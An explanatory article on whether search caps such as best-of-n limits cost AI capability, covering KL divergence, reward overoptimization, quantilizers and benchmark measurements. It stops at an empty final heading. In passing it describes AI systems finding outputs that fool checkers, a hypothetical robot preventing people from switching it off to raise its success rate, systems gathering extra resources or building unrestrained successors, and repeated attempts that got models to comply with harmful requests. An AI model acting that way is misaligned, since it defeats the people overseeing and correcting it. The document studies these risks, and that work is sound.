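# Does Limiting an AI's Search Cost Capability? The Dispute over Search Caps

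## What it means to cap a search, and what is in dispute

A search cap is a fixed limit on how much an AI system may search for a better answer before it responds. Many current systems search by producing several answers, or reasoning for longer, and keeping whatever scores best on an automatic measure. Because the measure is imperfect, a hard enough search may find bad answers that score well. A cap might prevent this, but researchers disagree about how much, if at all, it would reduce the system's capability.

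### One bug, many programs

A software company might use a language model to fix bugs. The model reads a bug report and writes a program, and automatic tests check it. One attempt often fails. Because the model picks its words partly at random, a second attempt gives a different program, so the company can ask for a hundred programs and keep one that passes.

The *policy* is the model before any selection among its outputs. The *checker* is the test suite, and the *proxy score* is the result it returns, either pass or fail or the number of tests passed. *True reward* is how good the program is by the standard people care about, meaning whether it removes the bug, breaks nothing else and leaves code that others can maintain. The search uses only the proxy score, not true reward. A *false positive* is a wrong program that the checker accepts or ranks highest.

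*Best-of-n* draws n candidates from the policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score. The checker can also be a proof assistant (software that verifies every step of a formal proof), a human judge, or a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer). This crude method competes with more elaborate ones. OpenAI's post *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that best-of-64 outperformed reinforcement learning on WebGPT, a question-answering model with web access. The 64 attempts also let the model browse many more websites, which may explain part of the gain.

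Best-of-n increases *breadth*, the number of alternatives a system tries. *Depth* is how far it carries one line of planning or reasoning, which here means how long the model thinks before it writes or how often it revises a program after a failed test. The *search budget* covers both. Writing a hundred programs without revision takes about as much compute as writing ten and revising each nine times. A *cap* sets the maximum budget in advance. Under a cap of sixteen programs, the company stops at the sixteenth even if none has passed.

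### How far a search moves the output

The number of candidates measures how much computation a search uses, while researchers use the *KL divergence* to measure how much the search changes the output. It compares the probability that the whole search returns a given program with the probability that a single draw from the policy produces it. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, averaged over the programs the search returns. If the search changes nothing, the ratio is always 1 and the divergence is 0. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, and one nat corresponds to a ratio of about 2.7.

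For best-of-n the standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

and the derivation is short. Rank everything the policy might write by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw lands anywhere on this scale with equal probability. The best of n draws lands at rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which piles up near 1. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹), and since log u averages −1/n for the winner, the formula follows. (A random pick from the top 1/n of all programs would give log n exactly. Best-of-n is gentler by up to one nat.)

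Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as an equality, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one of which the checker prefers. Best-of-n returns the worse output with probability 1/2ⁿ, so increasing n can only raise the chance of the better output from one half to nearly one, and the divergence never exceeds log 2.

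| Candidates (n) | Upper bound (nats) | Exact value with two equally likely outputs (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 |

The bound is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that n draws rarely repeat one, and no two outputs tie on the proxy score. Long programs seldom repeat, but a pass/fail suite gives thousands of different programs the same score, so they do tie. OpenAI notes that taking the first sample that falls inside some set gives a divergence equal to minus the logarithm of the set's probability. If the suite passes one program in a hundred, the divergence levels off at log 100, or 4.6 nats, however many programs the company draws.

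A cap on n therefore limits how far the output can drift from the policy, however good or bad the checker is. Under a cap of sixteen, no program becomes more than sixteen times as likely as it was in a single draw. Because the limit is logarithmic in n, drift also grows slowly as the search widens. OpenAI found that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically drift about 10 nats before true reward began to decline, and best-of-n would need around 60,000 candidates to get that far. OpenAI also warns in the same post that "not all nats are equal", so a safe distance for one method may not be safe for another.

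### Where the wish for a cap comes from

The wish to limit search arose from worries about systems far more capable than a bug-fixer. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) listed research problems for artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with the general abilities of a person or better. He wanted a system that could paint all cars pink without turning everything within its reach into pink cars. *Mild optimization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, reduces the task to painting one car and explains why even this has no natural stopping point. A plan that succeeds with probability 0.999 is worse than one that succeeds with probability 0.9999, so a system that maximises the probability always has a use for more resources.

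MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) describes a robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time if it simply walks over and makes a sandwich. Part of the remaining risk is that somebody switches it off, so a plan that prevents people from interfering would raise its chance of success by a fraction of a percent.

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, named the remedy *mild optimization*, which means pursuing a goal well enough and then stopping, rather than spending more resources to reach the optimum. They considered how to design such a system an open problem. A cap is the simplest candidate, and they mention two related practices. Engineers stop training a model early, before it fits the noise in its training data, and game designers limit the search depth of computer opponents so that people enjoy playing against them.

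A cap is cruder than mild optimization. "Stop at the first program that passes" is a threshold rule, close to what Taylor and colleagues wanted, and on a hard bug it may run through ten thousand programs. "Stop at sixteen programs" applies whether or not any has passed. Threshold rules can fail too. If a clever system is asked for a plan with a 99.9% chance of making at least 1,234,567 paper clips, the first plan it considers may be to make as many as physics allows, which easily meets the threshold.

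Taylor and colleagues also doubted that limited resources would keep systems mild. Many present systems are mild only because they lack resources, and this becomes harder to rely on as systems improve. A limit on candidates does little if the system can obtain computing power elsewhere or, according to LessWrong, if it can build a second system that searches without restraint. Taylor and colleagues suggested looking for a penalty that leads a system to reach its goal quickly and with little waste, rather than one that makes it less intelligent.

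Early in the discussion, MIRI also wanted safe systems that would not need significantly more computing than competing systems. The performance or money that a developer gives up for safety is called the *alignment tax*, and the dispute over caps is largely about its size.

### Two claims about the cost

A search cap is *free* on a given kind of task if the system's average true reward at the cap is at least as high as at the larger budget the developer would otherwise have used. Testing this requires judgements of true reward, both at the cap and beyond it, that do not come from the checker. The case for free caps rests on true reward rising and then falling as the search budget grows. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) write in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that optimizing an imperfect proxy too much can hinder performance on the real objective. The *peak* is the budget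 at which true reward is highest. *Overoptimization* is the stage beyond the peak, where more search still raises the proxy score but lowers true reward.

A cap reduces capability *in proportion* if halving the budget halves the chance of success. The argument that it does depends on solutions being rare. Let p be the *single-attempt success rate*, the probability that one candidate solves the task. With independent draws and a faultless checker, n candidates succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to n·p as long as n·p is small. For a bug that the model fixes once in a thousand attempts, a hundred programs give a 9.5% chance of success and fifty give 4.9%. The loss is less than proportional when success is likely. For the same bug, 2,000 programs give an 86% chance and 1,000 still give 63%. Measuring success at two budgets, on tasks where success is still uncommon, would test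 whether the loss is proportional.

Both claims can be true, or nearly so, of the same model. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify*, derived an exact formula for a system that submits a random program from those that passed, or nothing if none did. Let s be the probability that a program passes and a the probability that it passes and is correct. Then

success = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

The first factor is the share of passing programs that are correct, and more search doesn't improve it. The second is the chance that at least one program passes. While n is small, the formula behaves as if the checker were perfect, and on the once-in-a-thousand bug a cap reduces success in proportion to the reduction in n. But for an easy bug that the model fixes in 30% of attempts, with a test suite that passes every correct program and 5% of wrong ones, the success rate is 89.4% with sixteen programs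 and 89.6% with a thousand.

Benchmarks mix the two kinds of task. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct one 96% of the time. Iyengar reports that they do so only 61% of the time, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

The easy bug also shows how hard it is for a cap to be strictly free. Iyengar's formula never falls as n grows, so with a pass/fail checker and this way of counting success, sixteen programs remain slightly worse than a thousand. A strictly free cap would require success to fall at some point as n grows, which can happen with graded scores. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the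 highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. More candidates keep helping if correct answers dominate the top scores, but do harm if wrong answers dominate. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where*, looked for such declines in real candidate pools from several domains and found few, all in code generation. On that evidence, nearly free caps should be much easier to find than strictly free ones.

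Another objection is that a cap loose enough to preserve capability may still leave dangerous outputs within reach, in which case it would have little benefit.

### Two things that "capability" may mean

Some of the disagreement arises because people mean different things by the capability that a cap removes. Some mean success on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with automatic grading, and others mean true reward.

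An invented case shows how far these can drift apart. A company has 100 bugs. Fifty are within the model's reach, with a single-attempt success rate of 30%, and the other fifty are beyond it, so that no attempt is ever right. The suite passes every correct program and, by accident, 1% of wrong ones. Iyengar's formula then gives these averages:

| | Cap of 10 programs per bug | Cap of 200 programs per bug |
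|---|---|---|
| Bugs with a passing program | 54 | 93 |
| Bugs truly fixed | 48 | 49 |
| Wrong programs submitted | 6 | 44 |

Under the tighter cap, the system loses more than two-fifths of its capability if scored by its test suite, but only one bug in 49 if scored by the bugs it repairs. If a wrong program does half as much harm as a right one does good, the larger budget is much worse than the smaller one.

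Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) use that last way of counting in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, and their result seems to contradict Iyengar's. They studied systems that resample programs until the unit tests pass, and found that the best number of attempts was often below ten. They count a false positive as a loss, whereas Iyengar's success rate treats it like an empty answer. *Mining or Synthesis* (2026), a paper on training models for mathematics, also shows that a success that comes after many failures is more likely to be a false positive than an early one.

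The size of the gap in practice depends on the tests. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, examined AI-written fixes for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. It found that the people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the benchmark's tests. METR does not consider this a fundamental limit on the models because the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

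Tests can also reject correct programs. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests from open-source projects can be overly strict, because their writers wanted to check one particular change and not every possible solution. A suite that rejects half of all correct programs halves each attempt's chance of passing with a correct fix. On a hard bug, the company then needs twice as many programs for the same chance of an accepted fix, so a cap of sixteen gives it the same chance as a cap of eight would with a suite that accepted every correct program.

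## The view that a well-placed cap costs nothing

If true reward rises and then falls as a search widens, a developer who stops at the peak gives up nothing and saves computing. Many researchers who work with reward models hold some version of this view. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a "consensus recipe" of keeping a trained system within a fixed KL divergence of the policy it started from. For best-of-n, that amounts to a cap on n. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) gives the recipe its strongest formal support, proving that, under mild assumptions, best-of-n with a well-chosen n wins pairwise comparisons about as often as any method that samples and scores candidates could.

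### An experiment with a stand-in for people

Human judgements of hundreds of thousands of answers are expensive, so Gao and colleagues, whose 2022 paper is the main source for the rise and fall, used a model instead. They treated the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as the true reward. This "gold" model scored pairs of answers to written instructions and marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to serve as checkers. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote the candidate answers, a checker picked the best of n, and the gold model scored the winner.

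One of their test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, a checker with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge". With a hundred it picked a sentence about a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 against 0.23 for the sponge. The gold model scored the sponge at 0.48 and the tornado at −0.34. At 30,000 candidates the winner was an answer about potholes, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, above the correct answer. Single questions jump about like this, and the gold model is plainly no perfect judge. Averaged over many questions, however, its scores trace a smooth curve, which Gao and colleagues fitted with the formula

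R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and R is the average gain in gold score over a single draw, measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The coefficient α is how steeply the gain rises at first, and β is how strongly the curve bends down. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it predicted the new results well when they extended the search to 60,000.

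The square root arises because the highest of n draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, and the KL divergence for best-of-n is close to log n. With a perfect checker, the gain would therefore be roughly proportional to d. Aouad and colleagues proved a matching upper limit. In their model, a divergence of K nats gives a gain of at most √(2K) standard deviations, whatever the selection method.

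Ordinary noise in the checker makes α smaller. If the proxy score is the true reward plus an independent random error, and both follow bell curves of equal spread, only half of any gain in proxy score is real. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of noise never makes true reward fall, so it can't explain β. They attribute β mostly to candidates unlike those in the checker's training data. If longer answers were always better in training, the checker may have learned to give longer answers higher scores, and a wide enough search will find an absurdly long one.

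### How flat the peak is

The slope of R is α − 2βd, which is zero at

d* = α/2β

Putting this back into the formula gives the reward at the peak:

R(d*) = α²/2β − α²/4β = α²/4β

Suppose, for illustration, that α = 1 and β = 0.2. The reward then peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25 nats. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 6.25 gives n of about 1,400.

| Candidates (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | True reward | Share of the peak |
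|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 54% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 79% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 94% |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 100% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 1.02 | 81% |

The reward is flat near its peak when plotted against log n. Any n from 50 to about 137,000 keeps at least 90% of the peak reward, and a developer who misses the best n by a factor of ten in either direction loses about 4% at most. This is because the reward is a parabola in d, which is flat at its top, and n affects d only through the square root of a logarithm. In this setting, a roughly placed cap therefore loses little reward unless it is very low.

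A cap of 100 candidates gives the same reward as a search through about 40,000, so it loses no reward only if the developer would otherwise have searched at least that widely. A developer who would have drawn 1,000 candidates loses almost 6% of the reward and saves 90% of the computing, which many would accept. Because the reward curve is flat near its peak, a wide search also does little harm in this setting, and a million candidates still keep 81% of the peak reward. By the formula, the reward would fall back to that of a single draw at about 200 billion candidates.

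### School mathematics

The gold model is a neural network, and it scored the pothole higher than the sponge. Mathematics problems offer a firmer standard because they have known answers. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, found a decline on such problems a year before Gao's paper. They wrote GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that a bright middle school student should be able to solve. For each training problem, a language model wrote 100 solutions, and the researchers labelled each one by whether its final answer was right. They used these labels to train a second model, the verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. On new problems, the system generated many solutions and returned the one the verifier rated highest.

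With models of 6 billion parameters, accuracy rose until the system drew 400 solutions per problem, then fell. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the drop to "the risk of finding adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". In most of their experiments they drew only 100 solutions, which captured most of the benefit with modest computation. Even so, the small model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that was trained on the same problems and answered once. A cap in the low hundreds therefore still allowed a gain that the researchers compare to a thirtyfold increase in model size.

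The decline depends on both the verifier and how the system uses its scores. Cobbe and colleagues improved accuracy further by letting the highest-rated solutions vote on the final answer. Voting worked best with the top three to five of 100 solutions, and with about the top thirty of 3,200. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that looks unlike typical ones, since the reward model is least reliable on such answers. In its experiments, ordinary best-of-n improved and then got worse as n grew, while the penalized version kept improving. A cap that does no harm to a system that simply takes the top score may therefore deprive a more careful system of useful search.

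### A peak that moves with the checker

Gao and colleagues found that β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, which they interpreted as a gain in robustness. A lower β moves the peak outward. The effect is easiest to see in their results for reinforcement learning, which trains the policy itself towards a higher proxy score. For these results they fitted a slightly different formula, R(d) = d(α − β log d), and could use the same α for every size of reward model. The slope of this curve is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d* = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from 7.4 nats to 20.1.

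For best-of-n, the effect on the number of candidates is even larger, because n grows exponentially with the divergence. The table keeps α at 1 and varies β, and its last column shows the result for a developer who keeps the cap of 1,400 from the earlier example.

| β | Candidates at the peak | Reward at the peak | Reward at a cap of 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
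| 0.15 | 180,000 | 1.67 | 1.56 |
| 0.1 | 200 billion | 2.50 | 1.88 |

A developer who improves the checker but doesn't raise the cap loses a little reward at first and eventually a quarter of what is attainable. A developer who switches to a worse checker and keeps the old cap loses the whole gain from searching. In the bottom row, the reward peaks at a search larger than any developer could run, so it would seem to rise without end, and every practical cap would reduce it.

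Gao and colleagues report that training a reward model on more comparisons, like making it larger, gave better gold scores and less overoptimization, although they found no clean formula for the relationship. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same ones four times did not.

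Aouad and colleagues supplied the missing formula in September 2026. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, which labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and checkers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The gain in gold score grew roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the divergence budget. This fitted their measurements closely, with R² between 97% and 99%. The reasoning behind it is simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. In their model the checker has learned nothing about any other answer, so a search can do no better than find the best of those it has learned about. Once K reaches about log M, a larger budget has nothing more to find. The researchers recommend a budget that grows in step with the logarithm of the data, and warn that if it grows any faster, "we risk over-optimizing against the proxy".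 For best-of-n, their rule, taken literally, lets the cap grow in proportion to the data, so that twice as many comparisons would justify twice as many candidates.

The formula's curve levels off instead of falling, which helps the case for this view. A cap set where the curve levels off would sacrifice no true reward, even if true reward never declined. However, real reward models do learn something about answers they have never seen, and the model of Aouad and colleagues accounts for this only through a single number, the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question.

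The policy seems to matter less than the checker. When Gao and colleagues replaced their policy with one of 6 billion parameters, it gained less from the search because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. They tried only two sizes of policy, but if the result holds generally, a developer could keep the cap when the policy improves and would need to revise it only when the checker changes.

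### Letting reliability set the cap

If a better checker justifies a wider search, the cap could follow the checker's reliability. Jeremy Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, proposes this for AI systems that plan and act. Such a system scores its plans by its own representation of what people want. Gillen argues that it should also know how reliable this representation is and cap its optimization accordingly, so that it is "dumber when in unfamiliar territory". The aim is to achieve "as much expected value as possible, within the limits set by its knowledge".

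He starts with a quantilizer, which ranks the plans an ordinary policy might produce and picks one at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the plan with the highest score. With q = 1/100, it searches about as hard as best-of-100. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the ordinary policy, so the average of any harm or error can't grow by more than a factor of 1/q. If the scores are off by 0.005 on average over the ordinary policy's plans, they are off by at most 0.5 on average over the plans this quantilizer picks.

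The reliability of the scores then determines the best q. Jessica Taylor had already proved a simple case, as Gillen acknowledges, in which the only information about reliability is that the scores are off by at most k on average over ordinary plans. In the worst case, all of the error sits in the top fraction q, and true reward there falls short of the proxy score by k/q. Suppose, for illustration, that proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top fraction q then has an average proxy score of 1 − q/2, and the true reward that the system can guarantee is

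1 − q/2 − k/q

The guaranteed true reward is highest when q = √(2k). With k = 0.005, the system should pick from the top tenth, which guarantees a true reward of 0.90. Picking from the top hundredth guarantees only 0.495, no better than picking a plan at random, and picking from the top thousandth guarantees nothing. If further training cuts the error to a quarter, the system may search twice as hard.

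As search increases, the guaranteed reward rises and then falls, much as the gold score did in Gao's experiment, but it describes only the worst case. True reward may keep rising past that peak if the errors are not concentrated among the highest scores. A cap set at the peak therefore sacrifices no guaranteed reward, but it may prevent the system from obtaining a good deal of additional reward.

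Gillen replaces the average error with a generalization bound, an upper limit on the system's average error on new cases that resemble its training data. Such bounds can be much higher than the true error. He cites a bound of about 16% for a program that reads handwritten digits, whose true error is an estimated 1.8%. In the example above, a bound nine times too high would make the search three times too narrow. Developers can get a tighter figure by testing the system on examples they held back from training, but they learn little this way about situations that never occur in the training data. Gillen lists such situations among the most important unsolved problems.

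Commenters on the post objected more generally that almost any way of restraining a system is optimal for some worst-case problem, so a proof that a cap is optimal means little unless the problem is the right one. Gillen agreed, but said his main contribution was to show that his problem is the right one, because it maximises average value without favouring plans whose scores are too high, and because its limit comes from a quantity with a clear meaning rather than from a guess.

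Others thought developers would not keep to the cap. Each small increase in search brings some gain and does little visible damage, so developers might keep raising the limit until it was too late. Gillen hoped people would be less tempted to tamper with a limit derived from theory than with one set by hand. He still concedes much of the objection, writing that the method "will strongly limit capabilities" until researchers are much better at teaching AI systems what people value, and that this will be "tempting to bypass". These admissions fit the view that a well-placed cap loses nothing only if the loss is measured against what a developer can guarantee. A competitor who doesn't ask for guarantees would see a large loss of capability.

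### What the view needs

The view holds only if true reward stops rising at a budget that a developer might actually reach. Khalaf and colleagues looked for a decline using very small checkers and 12,600 answers to each question, and found that true reward often rose and then collapsed. They also proved that a best-of-n curve has at most one turning point, though it may instead rise steadily. Gao and colleagues derived their laws from one kind of task, and they warn that the laws may break down once AI systems can deliberately manipulate the checker, which their own models were too weak to do. The laws also leave out the gap between what human judges mark as better and what people really want. If judges sometimes prefer answers that only look good, the real peak may come earlier than the measured one.

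Placing the cap well also requires knowing where the peak is, and a company that has only the proxy score cannot tell when it has passed the peak. Cobbe and colleagues had an answer key for every problem. Gao and colleagues could mark the peak on their curves because the gold model scored the winners at every n. Khalaf and colleagues offer a method for finding the best n, but it needs a sample of true reward scores for calibration.

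## The view that a cap cuts capability in proportion

Gao and colleagues measured a peak on tasks where a single draw often gives a usable answer and the search only looks for a better one. On some of the most valuable tasks, such as settling an open mathematical problem or breaking into a well-defended computer network, almost every attempt fails completely, and the search must find the rare one that succeeds. Each attempt a cap rules out is then a lost chance of success, and the case against caps depends on how much that chance is worth.

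### A solution that turns up once in ten thousand attempts

Suppose that the single-attempt success rate, p, is 1 in 10,000. The formula for independent attempts and a faultless checker, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, then gives these chances of success:

| Attempts allowed | Chance of success | Chance with half as many attempts | Share of successes lost by halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 200 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 50% |
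| 10,000 | 63% | 39% | 38% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 78% | 18% |
| 60,000 | 99.8% | 95% | 5% |

In the first two rows, halving the cap halves the chance of success, so the cap cuts capability in proportion. The loss shrinks once success is likely. Let q be the chance that the smaller budget fails. A budget twice as large fails with probability q², so it succeeds with probability 1 − q² = (1 − q)(1 + q). Halving the cap therefore keeps a share 1/(1 + q) of the successes, which is about half if the smaller budget nearly always fails and about 95% if it fails one time in twenty.

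The chance of success also never exceeds n·p, however good the checker is, because a cap limits how much search can raise the probability of any output, whether it is a good proof or a harmful plan. If the policy writes the proof once in 10,000 attempts, a system with a cap of sixteen finds it at most 0.16% of the time. A developer can make up for the cap by improving the policy, since a model with three times the success rate needs only about a third of the attempts, but a developer who also searches widely gets both gains.

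A cap does not make the search more efficient here either. If the system stops at its first success, the average number of attempts it makes is

(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p

which is the chance of success divided by p. Each success therefore costs 1/p attempts on average, or 10,000 in this example, whether the cap is a hundred or a million. A developer with a tight cap buys fewer solutions at the same price. In the cases where true reward has a peak, by contrast, the attempts beyond it are worth less than nothing.

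This result assumes that every task is equally hard. In practice, tasks differ, nobody knows p in advance, and each failure is evidence that p is low.

### Why the average over many tasks improves slowly

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, started from a puzzle about averages. On a single task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Two earlier groups had nevertheless found that the average success rate S over a whole set of tasks follows a much slower law,

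−log S ≈ a·n^(−b)

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the tasks. When S is close to 1, −log S is almost equal to the failure rate, so the law means that failures shrink as a power of n.

Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed the data from both groups. In one set, the Pythia models, a family of open language models, had attempted 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. In the other, researchers had repeatedly tried to make leading models comply with 159 harmful requests that the models were trained to refuse. On each problem or request, failures fell exponentially, as the formula predicts, and the slower decline appeared only in the average.

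The power law arises because tasks differ enormously in difficulty. Let p be a system's chance of solving a task in one attempt. After n attempts, the system has solved nearly all the tasks with p well above 1/n and almost none with p well below it, so the remaining failures are roughly the tasks with p below 1/n. If the share of tasks with p below a small value x is proportional to x^b, the failure rate is proportional to n^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the power law appears if and only if the success rates have this kind of tail near zero.

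If the exponent is 0.3, for example, doubling the number of attempts multiplies the failure rate by 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81, which removes about 19% of the failures. Making ten times as many attempts removes about half. On the single task in the table above, by contrast, doubling from 10,000 attempts to 20,000 removes 63% of the failures.

With the same exponent, the effect of a cap depends on which tasks a developer cares about. Suppose a system solves 90% of a set of tasks with 1,000 attempts each. By the power law, a cap of 100 attempts leaves it solving 81%. The cap removes 90% of the maximum budget but only a tenth of the successes, so the average loss is far from proportional. But the cap nearly doubles the failures, and most of the loss is on the hardest tasks. For a task with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt, the overall chance of success falls from 9.5% to 1.0%, which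 is almost exactly in proportion.

The power law also implies that, after n failures on a task, the next attempt has a probability of about b/n of succeeding. With b = 0.3, that is one in 330 after a hundred failures and one in 3,300 after a thousand. A cap therefore makes sense for a company with a long queue of similar bugs, which would do better to try the next bug than to continue with one that has already taken many attempts. A mathematician who wants to prove one particular theorem can't switch to another in the same way.

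Not every set of tasks has this tail. Meta's Llama 3 8B complied with every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law. If the policy can't solve some tasks, the average success rate levels off below 100%, and a cap set where it levels off doesn't reduce capability.

Schaeffer and colleagues also propose a more efficient way to estimate the exponent. If a model fails all of its first hundred attempts at a problem, its success rate on that problem is probably below a few percent, though the exact rate is unknown. Their method fits a curve to the distribution of success rates across all problems, including those with no successes, and uses it to estimate the results of more attempts. On simulated data with a known exponent, it needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation than the usual method to reach the same accuracy.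 A developer could use it to estimate how much capability a cap would remove without first running the wider search.

### What larger budgets added on seven benchmarks

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, have measured the gains from larger budgets directly. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026. They measured the search budget in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

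Their runs were long single attempts with room for revision, rather than independent draws. In each run a model could submit up to 999 answers, and on three of the five main benchmarks it could also use software tools. Whenever a run's history grew past 130,000 tokens, the system replaced the older part with a summary so the model could continue. A run ended when it exhausted its budget, or when a second model judged that three or more answers in a row were equivalent. Each model made ten runs at every task. In five, it learned only that its answer had been saved. In the other five, it learned whether the answer was correct or how many points it had earned, and the run stopped at the first fully correct answer.

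McFadyen and colleagues compared performance at the budgets evaluators usually allow with performance at much larger ones. The gains below are averages over the six models and both kinds of run. They are in percentage points, except for HealthBench, which has its own scale. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
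|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
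| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench was small mostly because the budget grew by less than 40%, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. On HealthBench, raising the budget more than 600-fold added almost nothing. Every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, so a cap at that level would have barely lowered scores.

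The two largest gains are uncertain, with a spread almost as wide as the gain itself. FrontierMath contributed only twelve problems, so each is worth about eight percentage points, and McFadyen and colleagues warn that some of the problems may have been in newer models' training data. Even if the gains are accurate, they are far from proportional to the increase in budget. The models solved an average of 62.5% of the FrontierMath problems with 10 million tokens. With a cap at 1 million, a tenth of that budget, they would have lost about a fifth of their successes. On Humanity's Last Exam, with a cap at the usual budget, about one-eightieth of the larger one, they would have lost a little over a quarter.

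The two remaining benchmarks test hacking, and McFadyen and colleagues reused earlier data from the Institute for both. Ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag exercises, which require finding a piece of text hidden in a protected system, with up to 50 million tokens per run. At that limit, all ten were still gaining at a rate of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Five models attempted *The Last Ones*, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens, and three were still gaining at the limit. The other two had levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, was too weak to get further, while Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had already completed most of the attack. A somewhat lower cap would have made little difference to either of them.

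Newer models generally reached higher scores at the largest budgets. On the capture-the-flag exercises, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, they also gained more from each tenfold increase in budget, though the other benchmarks showed no clear trend of this kind. To find the cause, McFadyen and colleagues separately measured which tasks a model could solve in at least two runs, how often it solved them, and how many tokens it needed. Newer models solved harder tasks and did so more reliably, but their token savings were uneven. In terms of the arithmetic above, they had raised p on hard tasks from almost zero to a level where search is worthwhile.

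A cap that doesn't reduce one model's performance may therefore reduce its successor's considerably. Gao and colleagues found that performance peaked at almost the same divergence with a larger policy, which suggested that a developer could keep the same cap. But performance peaked there because of a flaw in the checker, and the larger policy didn't change that flaw. When the policy itself limits performance, a wider search finds more with a better policy.

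On Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, however, newer models tended to gain less from repeated submissions, because they more often solved a task on the first one. Each trend is based on at most ten models, and usually only six, so both patterns are tentative.

### Curves that cannot fall

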